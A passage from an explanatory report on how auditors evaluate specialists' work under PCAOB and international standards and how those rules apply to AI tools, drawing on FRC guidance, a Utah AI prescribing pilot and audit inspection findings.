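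The staff illustrate the factors with an oil and gas company that employs an experienced engineer to help estimate its reserves. The company uses the estimate in several parts of its accounts. A substantial portion of the engineer's pay depends on the company's earnings, and the engineer reports to the chief financial officer. The auditor considers the risk of misstatement high and the engineer's work significant, so the auditor needs more persuasive evidence and has to pay more attention to the data, assumptions and methods that matter most to the engineer's findings.

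In another example, a manufacturer hires an actuary to calculate its pension obligation. The risk is again high and the work significant. But this actuary has extensive experience, works for a highly regarded firm with many clients, and has no other relationship with the company. The auditor therefore doesn't have to examine the work as closely as if the actuary were less skilled or the company had more influence over the actuary.

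Both specialists are experienced, so the main difference between the two cases is the company's influence over them. The engineer earns more if the reserves look bigger, while the actuary has little to gain from a smaller pension figure. But in both cases the staff assume the auditor will evaluate the data, assumptions and methods.

An auditor can use the same reasoning to decide how to spread effort over many similar documents. In the staff's third example, a lender holds property appraisals for its mortgages. An appraisal deserves more attention if it supports a large loan whose value depends mainly on the property than if it supports one of a portfolio of small loans with a low risk of default. An auditor with 4,000 contract summaries could sort them in much the same way.

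The auditor can use the four factors to decide when to do more work, but not how much more. Two competent auditors could agree on all four and still do quite different amounts of work on the same pension. The staff say their examples don't prescribe specific procedures. This lack of detail is probably unavoidable in a rule that covers oil fields as well as pensions, but it makes it harder for an inspector to say that an auditor did too little, except in clear cases.

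### The international test

ISA 620, the international standard on experts, covers experts whom the auditor employs or hires. Another standard covers the company's experts. ISA 620 requires the auditor to evaluate whether the expert has the necessary competence, capabilities and objectivity. The IAASB (2026) defines competence as the nature and level of the expert's expertise, and capability as the ability to exercise it in the circumstances of the job. A skilled actuary with two days to value a large pension plan is competent but may not be capable. The PCAOB has no separate heading for capability.

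The auditor also has to evaluate whether the work is adequate for the audit, including its findings, significant assumptions and methods, and source data, much as under the American rules. This requires a sufficient understanding of the expert's field. The FRC suggests that auditors can get this from courses, from experience with similar companies, or by talking to the expert and to other auditors. They need much less training than an actuary, but enough knowledge to do more than read the report's conclusions.

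If the source data are highly technical, the expert may test them, and the auditor can then ask about those tests or review them. The FRC also says the auditor can check the findings by reading the expert's working papers, watching the expert at work, looking up published statistics, confirming facts with third parties or consulting another expert. The auditor may also repeat calculations but doesn't have to.

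Once the auditor has followed the standard and found the work adequate, they may accept the expert's conclusions as evidence. This is close to Hardwig's view of trust in experts. But the auditor keeps sole responsibility for the opinion. An auditor who gives a clean opinion is not allowed to mention the expert in the report unless a law or regulation requires it, so that readers don't think the expert shares the blame.

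### When an expert fails the test

Until recently, ISA 620 only implied that an auditor could not use the work of an expert who failed the test, according to the IAASB staff's *Basis for Conclusions* (2026). The board first proposed to clarify this in the explanatory notes. Some respondents thought that was enough, but several others, including an international forum of audit regulators, wanted an explicit requirement, partly because not every country adopts the ethics code that contains one. The board agreed, and its January 2026 amendments forbid the auditor to use such an expert's work. They apply to audits of periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026, so the first accounts affected for calendar-year companies will be those for 2027.

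The ban treats competence and objectivity differently. An auditor who finds a threat to the expert's objectivity can try to remove or reduce it to an acceptable level, for example by giving part of the work to someone else. The ban applies only if that fails. Sometimes no safeguard would be enough, such as when the expert played a significant role in preparing the information the auditor is checking.

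The ethics code comes from the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA). IESBA's *Revisions to the Code Addressing Using the Work of an External Expert* is stricter than ISA 620 in one respect, because it also forbids an accountant to use an outside expert's work if the accountant can't determine whether the expert is fit. If the company is a "public interest entity", a category with stricter rules, the auditor must ask the expert for written information on 15 matters, including loans, gifts, litigation and family members' positions. IESBA's staff Q&A, *Using the Work of an External Expert* (2025), confirms that the auditor can't use the work of an expert who refuses to provide this information, even if the reason is a confidentiality law.

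| Problem with an outside expert whom the auditor has hired | PCAOB | International rules |
|---|---|---|
| The expert lacks the skill | The auditor does not use the work | The auditor does not use the work |
| The expert has ties to the company | The auditor does additional work or hires someone else | The auditor applies safeguards, and does not use the work if they aren't enough |
| The auditor can't determine whether the expert is fit | No specific provision | The ethics code forbids using the work |
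| The expert is fit but the work is inadequate | The auditor or the expert does more work | The same, and if the problem remains, the auditor may have to modify the opinion |

One reason for the ethics rules was that accountants might rely too much on experts they haven't properly evaluated. IESBA's *Basis for Conclusions* (2025) describes this risk and says the ban on unfit experts has no exceptions. Still, IESBA decided against holding experts to the full independence rules for auditors because it considered this burdensome, unworkable and unenforceable. The FRC seems to have been less worried about these problems, since its 2019 standard already required auditors of public interest entities to get confirmation of independence from outside experts.

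The evaluation can also come too late to be impartial. IESBA staff allow an expert to start work before the auditor has finished evaluating them, since deadlines may make this necessary. But the staff warn that the auditor might face pressure to accept the work once much of it is done.

Even when an expert passes the test, the auditor may be unable to judge the work. IESBA notes that the accountant may lack the expertise to understand and explain the findings, may lack the time to evaluate them, or may feel pressure to defer to the expert's perceived authority. The later section on professional scepticism discusses the pressure to defer.

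### Checking a pension without redoing it

An invented case shows how much these checks can catch. A company has promised pensions that, correctly calculated, would cost $500 million in today's money. An error of $10 million would be material. The company's actuary has used a discount rate that is half a percentage point too high, and the company has left some members off the list it sent.

The discount rate converts future payments into today's money. At 5% a year, a payment of $1,000 due in 14 years is worth about $505 today, and at 5.5% it is worth about $473. A higher rate therefore makes the pensions look cheaper. How much cheaper depends on the obligation's duration, which is roughly the percentage by which it shrinks if the rate rises by one percentage point. Here the duration is 14 years, so the calculation is:

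$500 million × 14 × 0.005 = $35 million

The rule is approximate and slightly overstates the effect of a rise, but the error is clearly more than three times the material amount.

The missing members account for 3% of the obligation, and 3% of $500 million is $15 million. That error alone would be material too. With both errors, the company would report about $451 million, or $49 million too little. (The total is slightly less than $50 million because the missing pensions would also have been discounted too heavily.)

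To find the first error, the auditor needs to know where the discount rate came from. Accounting rules tie it to the yields on high-quality bonds, and the auditor can look up the yields on those that mature at about the time the pensions fall due. If those bonds yield 5% and the actuary used 5.5%, the auditor can estimate the effect with the multiplication above, using the duration from the actuary's report. By the same calculation, a $10 million error corresponds to about 0.14 percentage points, so an unexplained gap of half a point is far too large to ignore, while a gap of 0.05 points would not matter much by itself.

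Members missing from the list are harder to find because nothing in the actuary's report would look wrong. Checking that people on the list exist would not reveal them either. The auditor has to start from other records, such as the payroll and pension payments, and check whether the people in them are on the list. If 3% of the members are missing, a random sample of 100 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰), while a sample of 25 has only about a 53% chance.

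Those figures assume that the missing members have average pensions. If they are long-serving managers with large pensions, they might make up only 1% of the people, and the chance that a sample of 100 includes at least one of them drops to about 63%. The auditor could also check everyone whose pension is above a certain amount, a selection method the PCAOB allows. People who have left the company but not yet retired may appear in neither the payroll nor the payments, so the auditor would also need a list of leavers.

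A rough check on the total could reveal either error. Suppose last year's correct figure was $480 million. Interest at 5% adds $24 million, benefits that workers earned this year add $16 million, and payments to pensioners subtract $20 million, which gives $500 million. If the actuary reports $465 million, the auditor should ask why the figure is $35 million lower. There might be a good explanation, such as an actual rise in bond yields. The check would not reveal missing members if the same members had been left out last year.

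An auditor can make these checks without rebuilding the actuary's model, and one who makes them would probably refuse to approve the wrong figure. Their approval therefore depends on whether the work is right, at least for errors like these. The checks could still miss a mistake inside the model, such as the wrong retirement age for one small group. If that risk is high, the auditor may need their own actuary.

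### What carries over to AI output

Much of this applies to AI output with little change. An auditor with 40 AI summaries can check that the tool received all 40 contracts, with their appendices, before assessing how well it summarised them. The auditor can ask whether the instructions about which terms to include are reasonable, as with an actuary's assumptions, and can record which checks the tool makes and which are left to people. AI products often warn that they can make mistakes and that users should check the output. If an actuary's report contained this warning, an auditor would ordinarily have to do additional work.

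The four factors are also useful for assessing an AI tool. The risk and the significance of the work don't depend on who or what did it. Test results can replace credentials as evidence of skill if the tests resemble the job. A tool that is good at summarising leases may be poor at summarising sales contracts, just as an actuary who specialises in insurance may lack expertise in pensions. A company's finance team could influence the result by rerunning the model with different instructions until it produced a figure they liked, even though the model has no bonus that depends on earnings.

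When the PCAOB adopted the 2018 amendments, it considered how technology, including artificial intelligence, might change the use of specialists, and it thought the amendments were flexible enough to accommodate new technology. It did not consider whether a model could take a specialist's place. The next section covers rules for AI tools themselves.

An actuary's licence and reputation are evidence of skill, and they also give the actuary a reason to be careful and to refuse an unreasonable request. An actuary who makes a bad mistake could lose their licence, damage their career and perhaps be legally liable. IESBA lists good standing with a professional body and published disciplinary actions among the things to consider about an expert. A model has no licence or career to lose and can't be held liable. The company that sells it may have a reputation to protect and some contractual liability,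 but it hasn't seen the 40 contracts and doesn't vouch for any particular summary.

IESBA also asks whether the expert can explain their work, including the inputs, assumptions and methods. A model can produce an explanation on request, but the explanation may not accurately describe how the model reached its output, so checking the output against the contract is safer.

Models may also make the same mistakes for many clients at once. Suppose 100 audit teams each have a 5% chance of missing a certain kind of refund clause. If they all use different lawyers whose mistakes are independent, about five teams will miss it, and more than 15 would be extremely unlikely. If they all use one model that either recognises the clause or doesn't, there is a 5% chance that every team misses it and a 95% chance that none does. The average is still five, but the worst case is much worse. However, a shared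 mistake is easier to correct everywhere if someone notices it.

Human experts can make correlated mistakes too, since actuaries often use the same mortality tables and large actuarial firms have many clients. The correlation could be much stronger with AI models. IESBA considers whether two or more parties would be likely to produce much the same work, but such agreement provides little assurance if they all use the same model.

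IESBA staff let an audit firm use one expert for several clients if the firm evaluates the expert separately for each. The PCAOB's four factors also apply to one audit at a time. A $1 million omission might deserve little attention in a single audit of a large company, but if the same model made it in 300 audits, the omissions would total $300 million, and none of the 300 auditors would have had a reason to look for it.

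## What an auditor must establish before relying on an AI tool

The rules on specialists require an auditor to do some checking of even an eminent actuary's work. An audit firm has to assess that work one company at a time, but it can have a central team test an AI tool once and then give the tool to hundreds of audit teams. If the central tests are good enough, perhaps the auditor on a particular audit doesn't need to check each output at all, though the rules allow no such exemption for a specialist's work.

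The FRC's guidance of March 2026 does go that far in one of its two worked examples. According to the FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026), no other audit regulator had published guidance on such tools. The FRC wrote it for the central teams that build AI tools and write a firm's audit instructions, and it mostly describes what firms may do, not what they must.

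### Three ways to go wrong

The FRC identifies three risks to audit quality. The tool may produce deficient output. An auditor may misuse sound output, for example by treating a risk score as a conclusion when it was only meant to inform the auditor's judgment. The firm's methodology, meaning its standing instructions on how to audit, may permit an approach that fails to meet the auditing standards even if the tool works and the auditor follows the instructions.

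Checking the output helps mainly with the risk that the output is deficient. An auditor who has misunderstood what a summary covers will probably misunderstand it on a second reading too, so the FRC suggests training and review by other members of the team. Flaws in the methodology are harder for an audit team to notice. For example, a tool may cover all 4,000 of a company's contracts but reveal less about each one than an auditor would have learned by reading 60. A firm could easily overrate the tool because of its wider coverage. The FRC accepts that it may be impossible to compare the two approaches numerically and leaves the comparison to professional judgment.

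The guidance lists five kinds of deficiency in language model output. Only two of them are likely to be visible to someone who reads a summary but not the contract.

| Deficiency | What it means | Example in a contract summary | Visible without the contract? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | The model made something up | A discount that the contract doesn't contain | Only if it is implausible |
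| Omission | Something that belongs in the output is missing | No mention of the refund clause | Almost never |
| Distortion | The output misrepresents meaning, emphasis or implications | "Faulty goods can be returned" when the contract allows any return | Rarely |
| Faulty reasoning | A conclusion is illogical or has no support | "The sale is final because the customer has paid" | Often |
| Inconsistency | The output contradicts itself or, without good reason, an earlier output | Payment is due in 30 days in one paragraph and 90 in another | Often |

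People can cause these deficiencies too. If an auditor asks a tool to summarise a long document without further instructions, the tool may shorten every part by about the same amount, so that a crucial clause gets no more room than the boilerplate. An auditor who uploads last year's memo may lead the tool to use outdated facts. In a tool with several steps, a small error in one step can grow in the next, and information can become distorted along the way even if every component works correctly.

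### Four kinds of mitigation

The FRC sorts the ways to reduce the risk of deficient output into system design, certification, staff education and governance, and human review and oversight.

Design measures include splitting a task into smaller steps, making the tool cite the passage behind each statement, and using fixed rules to reject impossible figures. A firm can also have one model review another's work. The FRC thinks the same model can meaningfully review its own work if it gets different instructions. That may well catch mistakes caused by chance or by the wording of the first prompt, but probably not those caused by a weakness in the model itself.

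A firm certifies a tool for one use at a time. It usually can't inspect the vendor's training data, and often can't inspect the model's internal logic, so testing the outputs matters more than it does for some other software. The FRC suggests testing ordinary cases, edge cases, a diverse range of cases, and cases that target known weaknesses. A firm may certify the tool again after an update that materially changes its performance, when a problem appears, or after enough time has passed. It may also start with a limited release, during which audit teams often carry out the full traditional procedure alongside the tool.

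Education and governance cover when auditors may use the tool, who writes the prompts, and how to review the output. One of the FRC's reasons for stricter rules is that reviewers may not reliably spot the tool's deficiencies. If human review is weak, the firm should therefore control more of what happens before the review.

The four kinds of mitigation can partly replace each other. If a tool does consistently well in tests and staff know how to use it, auditors can review its output less. If auditors write their own prompts, the central tests are a weaker guide to what the tool will do, so auditors should review more. The FRC also lets a firm accept a less accurate tool if the audit as a whole becomes safer. Suppose auditors who read a small sample of contracts have a 40% chance of finding a certain misstatement. A tool that scans every contract and leads them to it 80% of the time would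 be an improvement, even though it makes some mistakes.

### Reviewing an output and overseeing an agent

The FRC uses "review" to mean checking a tool's final output. "Oversight" applies to agentic tools and happens while they work. A person may read intermediate results, authorise the next action or choose what the tool should do. This happens at control points, which the firm might set after a certain step, before certain actions or after a set time.

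Suppose an agent extracts the payment terms from 40 contracts, calculates the revenue from each and drafts a memo. A control point after the extraction lets the auditor correct a misread term before it affects the calculation and the memo. But the FRC warns that the tool's output may be deficient because the person at the control point misunderstood the task, lacked technical knowledge or showed automation bias.

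Reviewers need enough competence to identify potential deficiencies. Accounting and auditing expertise may be sufficient, or the task may call for a specialist. The FRC says the review should evaluate whether the output is:

- appropriate for its intended use
- complete
- accurate
- internally consistent
- consistent with what the reviewer knows about the company

An auditor can check internal consistency from the output alone, but checking completeness requires something to compare it with. The FRC says that a review may therefore involve forming an independent view of some or all of the output. For a summary, the auditor could read the source. For an AI-generated list of risks of material misstatement, the auditor could identify risks themselves, and doing so before reading the tool's list makes them less likely to reproduce it.

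How much review an AI tool's output needs depends on the risk that remains after the other mitigations and on how much an undetected error would harm the audit. An auditor can't estimate the remaining risk without knowing something about how the tool performed in testing.

### Board minutes

Auditors often read a company's board minutes to learn where the accounts might be wrong. The FRC imagines a firm with a tool that summarises a year of minutes and highlights the parts most relevant to the audit. The tool first divides the minutes into numbered passages. A language model then summarises each meeting, looks for themes across all the meetings, and merges the results. Its instructions are to include a matter if in doubt and to cite the passages it used.

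The auditor must still read the minutes to check that the summary is complete and accurate. If part of the summary conflicts with what the auditor already knows about the company, or affects the risk assessment, the auditor has to examine the cited passages more closely. The tool therefore mostly supplements the auditor's own reading. It may save some time by showing the auditor where to concentrate, and may identify a theme the auditor missed.

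The firm considered whether a more complex tool might be accurate enough for auditors to skip the minutes. It decided that this was too uncertain with current models, and that auditors could get the same confidence more efficiently by reading the minutes. The firm required the reading for these reasons, not because it thought a person must always read the source, so a firm with better models could decide differently.

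### Choosing which contracts to test

The other example concerns revenue. Auditors often test a sample of sales contracts to see whether the company has recorded the revenue correctly. The FRC's imaginary firm uses AI to choose the sample:

1. The tool divides the contracts into numbered passages, and a model extracts content that may indicate risk.
2. The tool records unambiguous indicators, such as a refund term or an unusually long contract, as present or absent.
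3. The model evaluates the indicators that need interpretation, such as whether control of the goods passes to the customer gradually.
4. The tool calculates a risk score for each contract.
5. Every contract above a threshold goes into the sample, and the auditor tests it.

Nobody checks each contract's classification. The auditor considers whether the overall result fits their understanding of the company, and answers questions the tool flags when its confidence is too low. While testing the sample, they also watch for signs that the tool has classified the contracts poorly.

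The firm's technical specialists choose the indicators, their weights and the threshold. Suppose they give a refund clause three points and set the threshold at five. If contract 27 has a refund clause and no other indicator, it scores three and stays out of the sample, even though the model found the clause and the software added the points correctly. Lowering the threshold to two would include it, along with many harmless contracts.

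### Why the answers differ

The FRC says that the right amount of confidence depends on how the auditor will use and rely on the output. In the contract example, a person tests every contract that the tool selects. If the tool selects a harmless contract, the auditor wastes some time but doesn't reach a wrong conclusion about the accounts. The danger is that the tool leaves out a risky one. A summary of board minutes can mislead the auditor directly, because the auditor may base their understanding of the company on it.

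What the auditor would have done without the tool matters too. The firm's auditors already had to review the minutes, so letting them skip the reading would remove an existing check. They tested only a sample of the contracts, so most would have gone unread anyway. The tool changes which contracts they read, and the firm can compare the tool's selections with those of other risk-based methods.

The 40 AI summaries are more like the board minutes, even though they concern contracts, because an auditor who reads a summary instead of the contract relies on it for the terms themselves. An auditor could come to rely on the FRC's contract tool in a similar way by assuming that every contract it didn't select is fine. The FRC lists this as a risk of misuse, since auditors may believe they have no responsibilities for the contracts left out.

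### What testing can establish

Central testing can reveal errors that a review on a single audit would probably miss. Suppose a company has 1,000 contracts, of which 50 are risky, and the tool selects 100, including 45 of the risky ones. That is about nine times as many as a random sample of 100 would include. But an auditor who tests only the 100 selected contracts would not see the five risky ones among the other 900. Even if the auditor also read 60 of those 900 at random, the chance of finding at least one would be only about 29%.

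A central team can instead test the tool on contracts whose terms it already knows, and count the misses. The lower the miss rate the team wants to establish, the more contracts it needs. A tool that misses one refund clause in 20 has about a 5% chance of finding the clause in all 60 test contracts (0.95⁶⁰). To get equally strong evidence that the tool misses fewer than one in 100, the team would need a perfect result on about 300 contracts.

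The FRC considers performance in testing a good proxy for performance in use, because people don't review the individual classifications in either case. This works only if the test contracts are similar to those in the audit. For example, a tool might recognise refund clauses in general but always miss those called a "right of withdrawal". If 1% of the refund clauses in the tests use that phrase, the tool misses 1% of them. If a company uses the phrase in 30% of its refund clauses, the tool misses 30%. The imaginary firm therefore tests contracts from different sectors and with different terminology, and sets criteria that an audit must meet before the team may use the tool.

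Referring doubtful cases to the auditor doesn't solve this problem, because the tool won't refer a clause that it misreads but rates as certain. The firm tests the tool on some deliberately ambiguous contracts to see whether it refers them, but these tests provide little evidence about misreadings that the tool rates as certain.

The IAASB (2026) heard at roundtables that firms were adopting tiered certification, repeated testing and monitoring, but that adoption varied significantly from firm to firm. The next section covers what the FRC found when it reviewed certification at UK firms in 2025.

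### Who is exercising judgment

Nobody in the contract example judges whether contract 27 belongs in the sample. The specialists who set the weights and the threshold judge a general policy before they have seen the contract. Their judgment can be good, since they would presumably change the policy if the tests went badly. Carla's trust in the test results was reasonable for the same reason. But Carla recorded 1,000 classifications as individually reviewed, whereas the imaginary firm openly relies on the tests, and the auditor separately tests the selected contracts.

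The specialists know nothing about the company, so the auditor must judge whether the policy suits it. Suppose the auditor knows that in March the company began letting customers try products before buying them. The auditor should expect some of those contracts in the sample. If there are none, either the tool missed the new terms or the company didn't provide the contracts. An auditor who formed no expectation beforehand might find any sample consistent with their understanding of the company, and that review would be close to rubber-stamping.

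The auditor's judgment is also needed when the risk isn't in the contracts. A company might accept returns as a favour to good customers, even though its contracts forbid them. The tool would give those contracts low scores, and only someone who knew about the practice could see that the scores were misleading.

The central team judges how well the tool finds risky contracts in general, and the auditor judges whether the team's evidence applies to this company and how much the whole procedure proves. The auditor's approval adds something to the certification only if they would reject the sample, or do more work, when the tool doesn't suit the company, instead of running it just because the manual requires it.

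This division doesn't reduce the auditor's responsibility. ACCA's *FRC guidance on AI tools in audit engagements* notes that the human auditor is always accountable and that the FRC's guidance doesn't change this. The auditor therefore answers for a threshold that somebody else chose. That can be fair, as when a partner uses an actuary whom the firm has screened centrally, but the auditor needs to know what the tool tends to miss and which kinds of contracts the firm tested. Otherwise the knowledge and the responsibility end up with different people, as with Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's programmers and commanders.

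### A parallel from medicine

Utah is running a pilot in which doctors gradually stop approving each decision. The state has allowed the company Nolla Health to issue initial acne prescriptions by AI, with what Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, calls three stages of physician review. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the stages:

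| Stage | What the physician does | What the review can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Approves each prescription before the patient receives it | Prevent a bad prescription |
| Next stage, covering 500 patients | Reviews prescriptions afterwards, every day | Find a bad prescription and perhaps correct it |
| Final stage | Reviews a sample every week | Estimate how often the AI is wrong |

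By the final stage, the physician is mostly judging the tool, much as a certification team does. The low stakes help justify this. The system prescribes only topical treatments to adults, doesn't handle severe acne, and must choose from pre-approved treatment pathways.

The early stages can detect common errors but not rare ones. If one prescription in 1,000 were seriously wrong, there would be about a 90% chance of no such case in the first 100 patients, and about a 55% chance of none in the first 600. Nolla Health says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. That figure would be more informative alongside the rate at which clinicians rejected wrong recommendations. If most patients need the same cream, a system that recommended it to everyone would also have a high agreement rate.

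The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes the company fully responsible for monitoring and operating the system, and forbids its terms of service from disclaiming liability for harm from the AI's outputs. On paper, this differs from auditing, where a firm that buys an AI tool remains responsible for the audit whatever its contract with the vendor says.

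Some doctors reject the idea that testing can replace individual decisions. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected to an earlier pilot in which an AI renews prescriptions for chronic conditions. It argued that every refill requires reassessment, because the patient may have developed side effects or started another drug. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that the AI must pass complex or conflicting cases to a physician, and that patients and pharmacists can ask for human review. The disagreement is partly about whether the AI can recognise the cases that need a doctor. If a patient doesn't mention a new drug, the AI may treat the case as routine, although a doctor who didn't ask about it could make the same mistake.

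### Criticism of the FRC's guidance

The main criticism of the FRC's guidance is that it covers automation bias too briefly. *How helpful is FRC's guidance on generative and agentic AI?* (2026), an article from ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, quotes Daniel Clark, who chairs its Technology Faculty Board. Clark welcomed the reference to automation bias but was disappointed to find it "buried in just a single paragraph". He thinks the bias could harm auditors' professional judgment in the long term, and that the guidance contains far more about process and compliance.

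Clark's complaint is basically right. The FRC recommends teaching staff "strategies for avoiding" automation bias without naming any, and doesn't explain how reviewers would notice the bias in their own work. But Clark undercounts the references, since the FRC mentions the bias in five places. It lists the bias as a possible cause of bad decisions at control points, recommends training on it, tells both reviewers and overseers to bear it in mind, and includes it in the training for the board minutes tool.

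Some of the FRC's other advice should help. An auditor who has to read the minutes or list the risks independently can check a confidently worded AI summary against that work. These measures probably help more than a reminder to be careful, provided auditors carry them out. A later section covers the experiments on automation bias.

Clark also wanted advice on dealing with vendors, because most AI tools in auditing are features added to existing products. His colleague Ian Pay, ICAEW's head of data analytics and tech, pointed out that smaller firms lack the specialist teams assumed in the guidance and depend heavily on outside providers. In the contract example, if a vendor chose the risk indicators and ran the tests, a small firm's auditor is trusting a judgment made outside the firm. The FRC says that third-party assurance can be valuable but that a firm may still test the tool for its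 own use. Testing it on even a few dozen of the firm's own contracts would reveal frequent failures, but not rare ones.

### American and international rules

The PCAOB's *Amendments Related to Aspects of Designing and Performing Audit Procedures* (2024), on technology-assisted analysis, don't address AI specifically or how a firm should evaluate its tools. But the board's definition of a tool includes specialised software that generates information to aid an auditor's judgment, which could plausibly describe an AI tool that analyses contracts.

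The amendments clarify what an auditor should consider when investigating items identified in a detailed test. They also clarify that an auditor who uses one procedure for two purposes must achieve both. For example, if an auditor uses software to find unusual sales and also counts the result as evidence that the remaining sales are correct, the procedure must be good enough for both purposes. The amendments also emphasise that information must be detailed enough to be relevant.

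Another provision covers electronic information that a company received from outsiders and then gave to the auditor, such as customers' purchase orders. The auditor must understand where the information came from and how the company handled it, and must test either the information itself, to see whether the company modified it, or the company's controls over it. This check is important for AI summaries because an accurate summary could still mislead the auditor if someone at the company had deleted the refund clause from an order before uploading it.

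Audit firms found this provision hard to interpret. The Center for Audit Quality, an industry group, asked the PCAOB in its *Letter to the PCAOB Requesting Deferral of the Effective Date* (2025) to postpone the provision. The board responded that September with its *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025), and its staff added examples in October. The PCAOB lists the same effective date for all the amendments, which apply to audits of fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. For companies that use the calendar year, the 2026 accounts are the first affected.

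In August 2026, the IAASB also proposed changes to three of its standards, on audit evidence, responses to risk, and analytical procedures. Its *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* includes a new definition of audit evidence to suit a digital environment. The consultation closes on 15 December 2026, and the IAASB (2026) aims to complete the standards in the last quarter of 2027.

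The board is also writing four guides on how its existing quality management standards apply to AI tools. The guides add no new requirements, according to the IAASB's *Technology and the Future of Audit and Assurance*. The board published the first in November 2026. The second, due in early 2027, will cover what firms should do before they deploy a tool. The guide on how audit teams should use and oversee AI tools is due in April or May.

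## What inspectors find when reliance goes too far

Inspection reports are better evidence than guidance on AI tools of what auditors do when a deadline is close and the file already contains someone else's confidently worded report. Most of this evidence concerns reliance on actuaries, valuers and spreadsheets, because inspectors have so far seen little generative AI in the audits they examine.

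### How an inspection works

The FRC's *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026) covers inspections of 116 audits, 103 of them at the six largest firms. The FRC inspects the twelve largest firms every year and the others at least once every three or six years. It mostly chooses audits of companies that matter to the market, look risky or are in a sector it has prioritised.

Inspectors review selected areas of an audit rather than repeating all of it. They pick areas that are risky and significant to the accounts, most often revenue and the value of long-term assets, and examine the evidence the auditors obtained and the judgments they made. In every inspection they also look at the risk assessment, the planning and what the auditors told the audit committee, the company directors who oversee the audit.

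Each audit gets one of four grades: good, limited improvements required, improvements required, or significant improvements required. According to the FRC's *Key findings and good practice* (2025), a single "key finding" puts an audit in one of the bottom two grades. A key finding concerns the evidence, an important judgment or another important matter. Lesser findings can't push an audit below "limited improvements required", however many there are.

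In the FRC's 2025/26 inspections, 79% of audits received one of the top two grades, the same as the year before. Three audits needed significant improvements, down from ten. At the six largest firms, 83% of audits received one of the top two grades, compared with 46% at the other firms, although the FRC inspected only 13 audits at the latter.

Accounts can be correct even when the audit gets a poor grade. The grade usually means that the auditor didn't have enough evidence to know whether they were, which makes these grades unusually relevant to rubber-stamping.

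The grades are weaker evidence about how common such failures are. The FRC deliberately picks risky audits to inspect, so it warns against extrapolating from its findings to all of a firm's audits. This year it also inspected some lower-risk audits at the six largest firms and found no significant difference in quality, so the selection may distort the results less than expected.

Small numbers are a bigger problem for individual firms. At Forvis Mazars, the share of audits in the top two grades fell from 90% to 70%, but the FRC had inspected only ten audits each year and didn't consider the drop a sign of overall decline. If eight in ten of a firm's audits deserved a top-two grade, a random sample of ten would include nine or more of them about 38% of the time, and seven or fewer about 32% of the time.

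### A specialist's report in the file

In February 2025, the PCAOB staff listed five deficiencies they had observed in audits that used specialists.

| What the auditor did | What was missing |
|---|---|
| Put the company specialist's report in the audit file | Any other work to evaluate it |
| Tested the financial data and learned about the specialist's significant assumptions and methods | Tests of significant non-financial data, such as geological data or employee records |
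| Assessed the risks | Consideration of company filings or other information that contradicted the assessment or the specialist's report |
| Identified a risk in an estimate that a company specialist had helped to make | Appropriate tests to address that risk |
| Audited an area beyond their own knowledge and skill | A specialist to help |

An auditor who only files the report is rubber-stamping it, because they would have filed it whatever it contained. The auditor who tested the financial data did a fair amount of work and still failed, which may be more instructive.

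Suppose a company's engineer estimates that a field holds 50 million barrels of oil, assuming that the oil-bearing rock is 20 metres thick. The auditor checks the oil price, the production costs and the arithmetic and finds no mistakes, but does not check the thickness against the company's own survey data. If the data show a thickness of 16 metres and everything else stays the same, the field holds only 40 million barrels, and the auditor has approved an estimate that is 10 million barrels too high.

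Auditors may neglect data such as birth dates in an employee list or measurements from a well, because these aren't amounts of money and may come from departments the auditors rarely visit. Such data can still change the accounts more than most of the amounts they check.

Contrary information is often easier to find. If the engineer assumes 20 more years of production and the company's annual filing describes plans to abandon the field in five, the auditor can see the conflict without knowing any geology. The PCAOB staff describe firms that compare the specialist's significant assumptions and conclusions with related information in the financial statements, using a table. Some firms also list every assumption and method and record how risky each one is. An auditor could fill in these tables mechanically, but would at least have to put the two conflicting dates side by side.

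The PCAOB staff call the deficiencies illustrative and don't say how many audits had them, so the list is good evidence of how reliance on specialists goes wrong but can't be used to estimate how often it does.

### Estimates and experts in the FRC's inspections

The worst area in the FRC's published counts is impairment, which means reducing an asset's recorded value when it is no longer worth that much. Managers usually decide whether an impairment is needed by forecasting how much money the asset will bring in, so an optimistic forecast can keep a bad investment on the books at full value.

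| Area | Key findings, 2025/26 | Other findings, 2025/26 | Inspections of the area with findings, 2025/26 | Same, 2024/25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impairment of long-term assets | 11 | 17 | 49% | 47% |
| Provisions, including expected loan losses | 3 | 5 | 30% | 50% |
| Valuation of investments, property and financial assets | 3 | 7 | 29% | 33% |
| Inventory | 2 | 4 | 26% | 48% |
| Revenue | 4 | 19 | 24% | 19% |

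The impairment findings most often concerned how auditors evaluated and challenged managers' key assumptions. The revenue findings had no common theme. Impairment and revenue have been the two most significant areas for several years, so firms have had plenty of warning.

The clearest findings on experts come from the FRC's inspections of BDO, where only seven of the 14 audits inspected received one of the top two grades. On six audits, the FRC found inadequate evidence that the team had challenged key assumptions in valuing assets and liabilities. On five of those six, it also found too little evidence to support the involvement of the auditor's own expert. In some cases, the team hadn't sufficiently evaluated or challenged the expert's conclusions.

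BDO had tried to prevent such problems by making specific changes to improve quality on some audits. The FRC looked at eleven of these audits, and four still needed improvement. Adding a reviewer helps only if that reviewer looks at something that could change the outcome. On three audits, the partner in charge or the quality reviewer, a senior auditor who is supposed to challenge the team's work, hadn't reviewed and challenged the work enough in key areas.

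PwC found a different problem when it analyzed its own inspection findings. In an impairment case and an independence case, the audit team had not responded adequately to points raised by specialists and experts, partly because the specialists' or experts' analysis was unclear. The experts apparently did raise concerns in these cases, but an auditor can rely too much on having consulted an expert and fail to follow up on what the expert said.

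### Checks that could hardly have failed

The October 2025 report covers key findings from the two previous inspection cycles at the twelve largest firms. Its appendix, the FRC's *Audit Quality Review* (2025), describes anonymised cases in enough detail to show what the auditors did.

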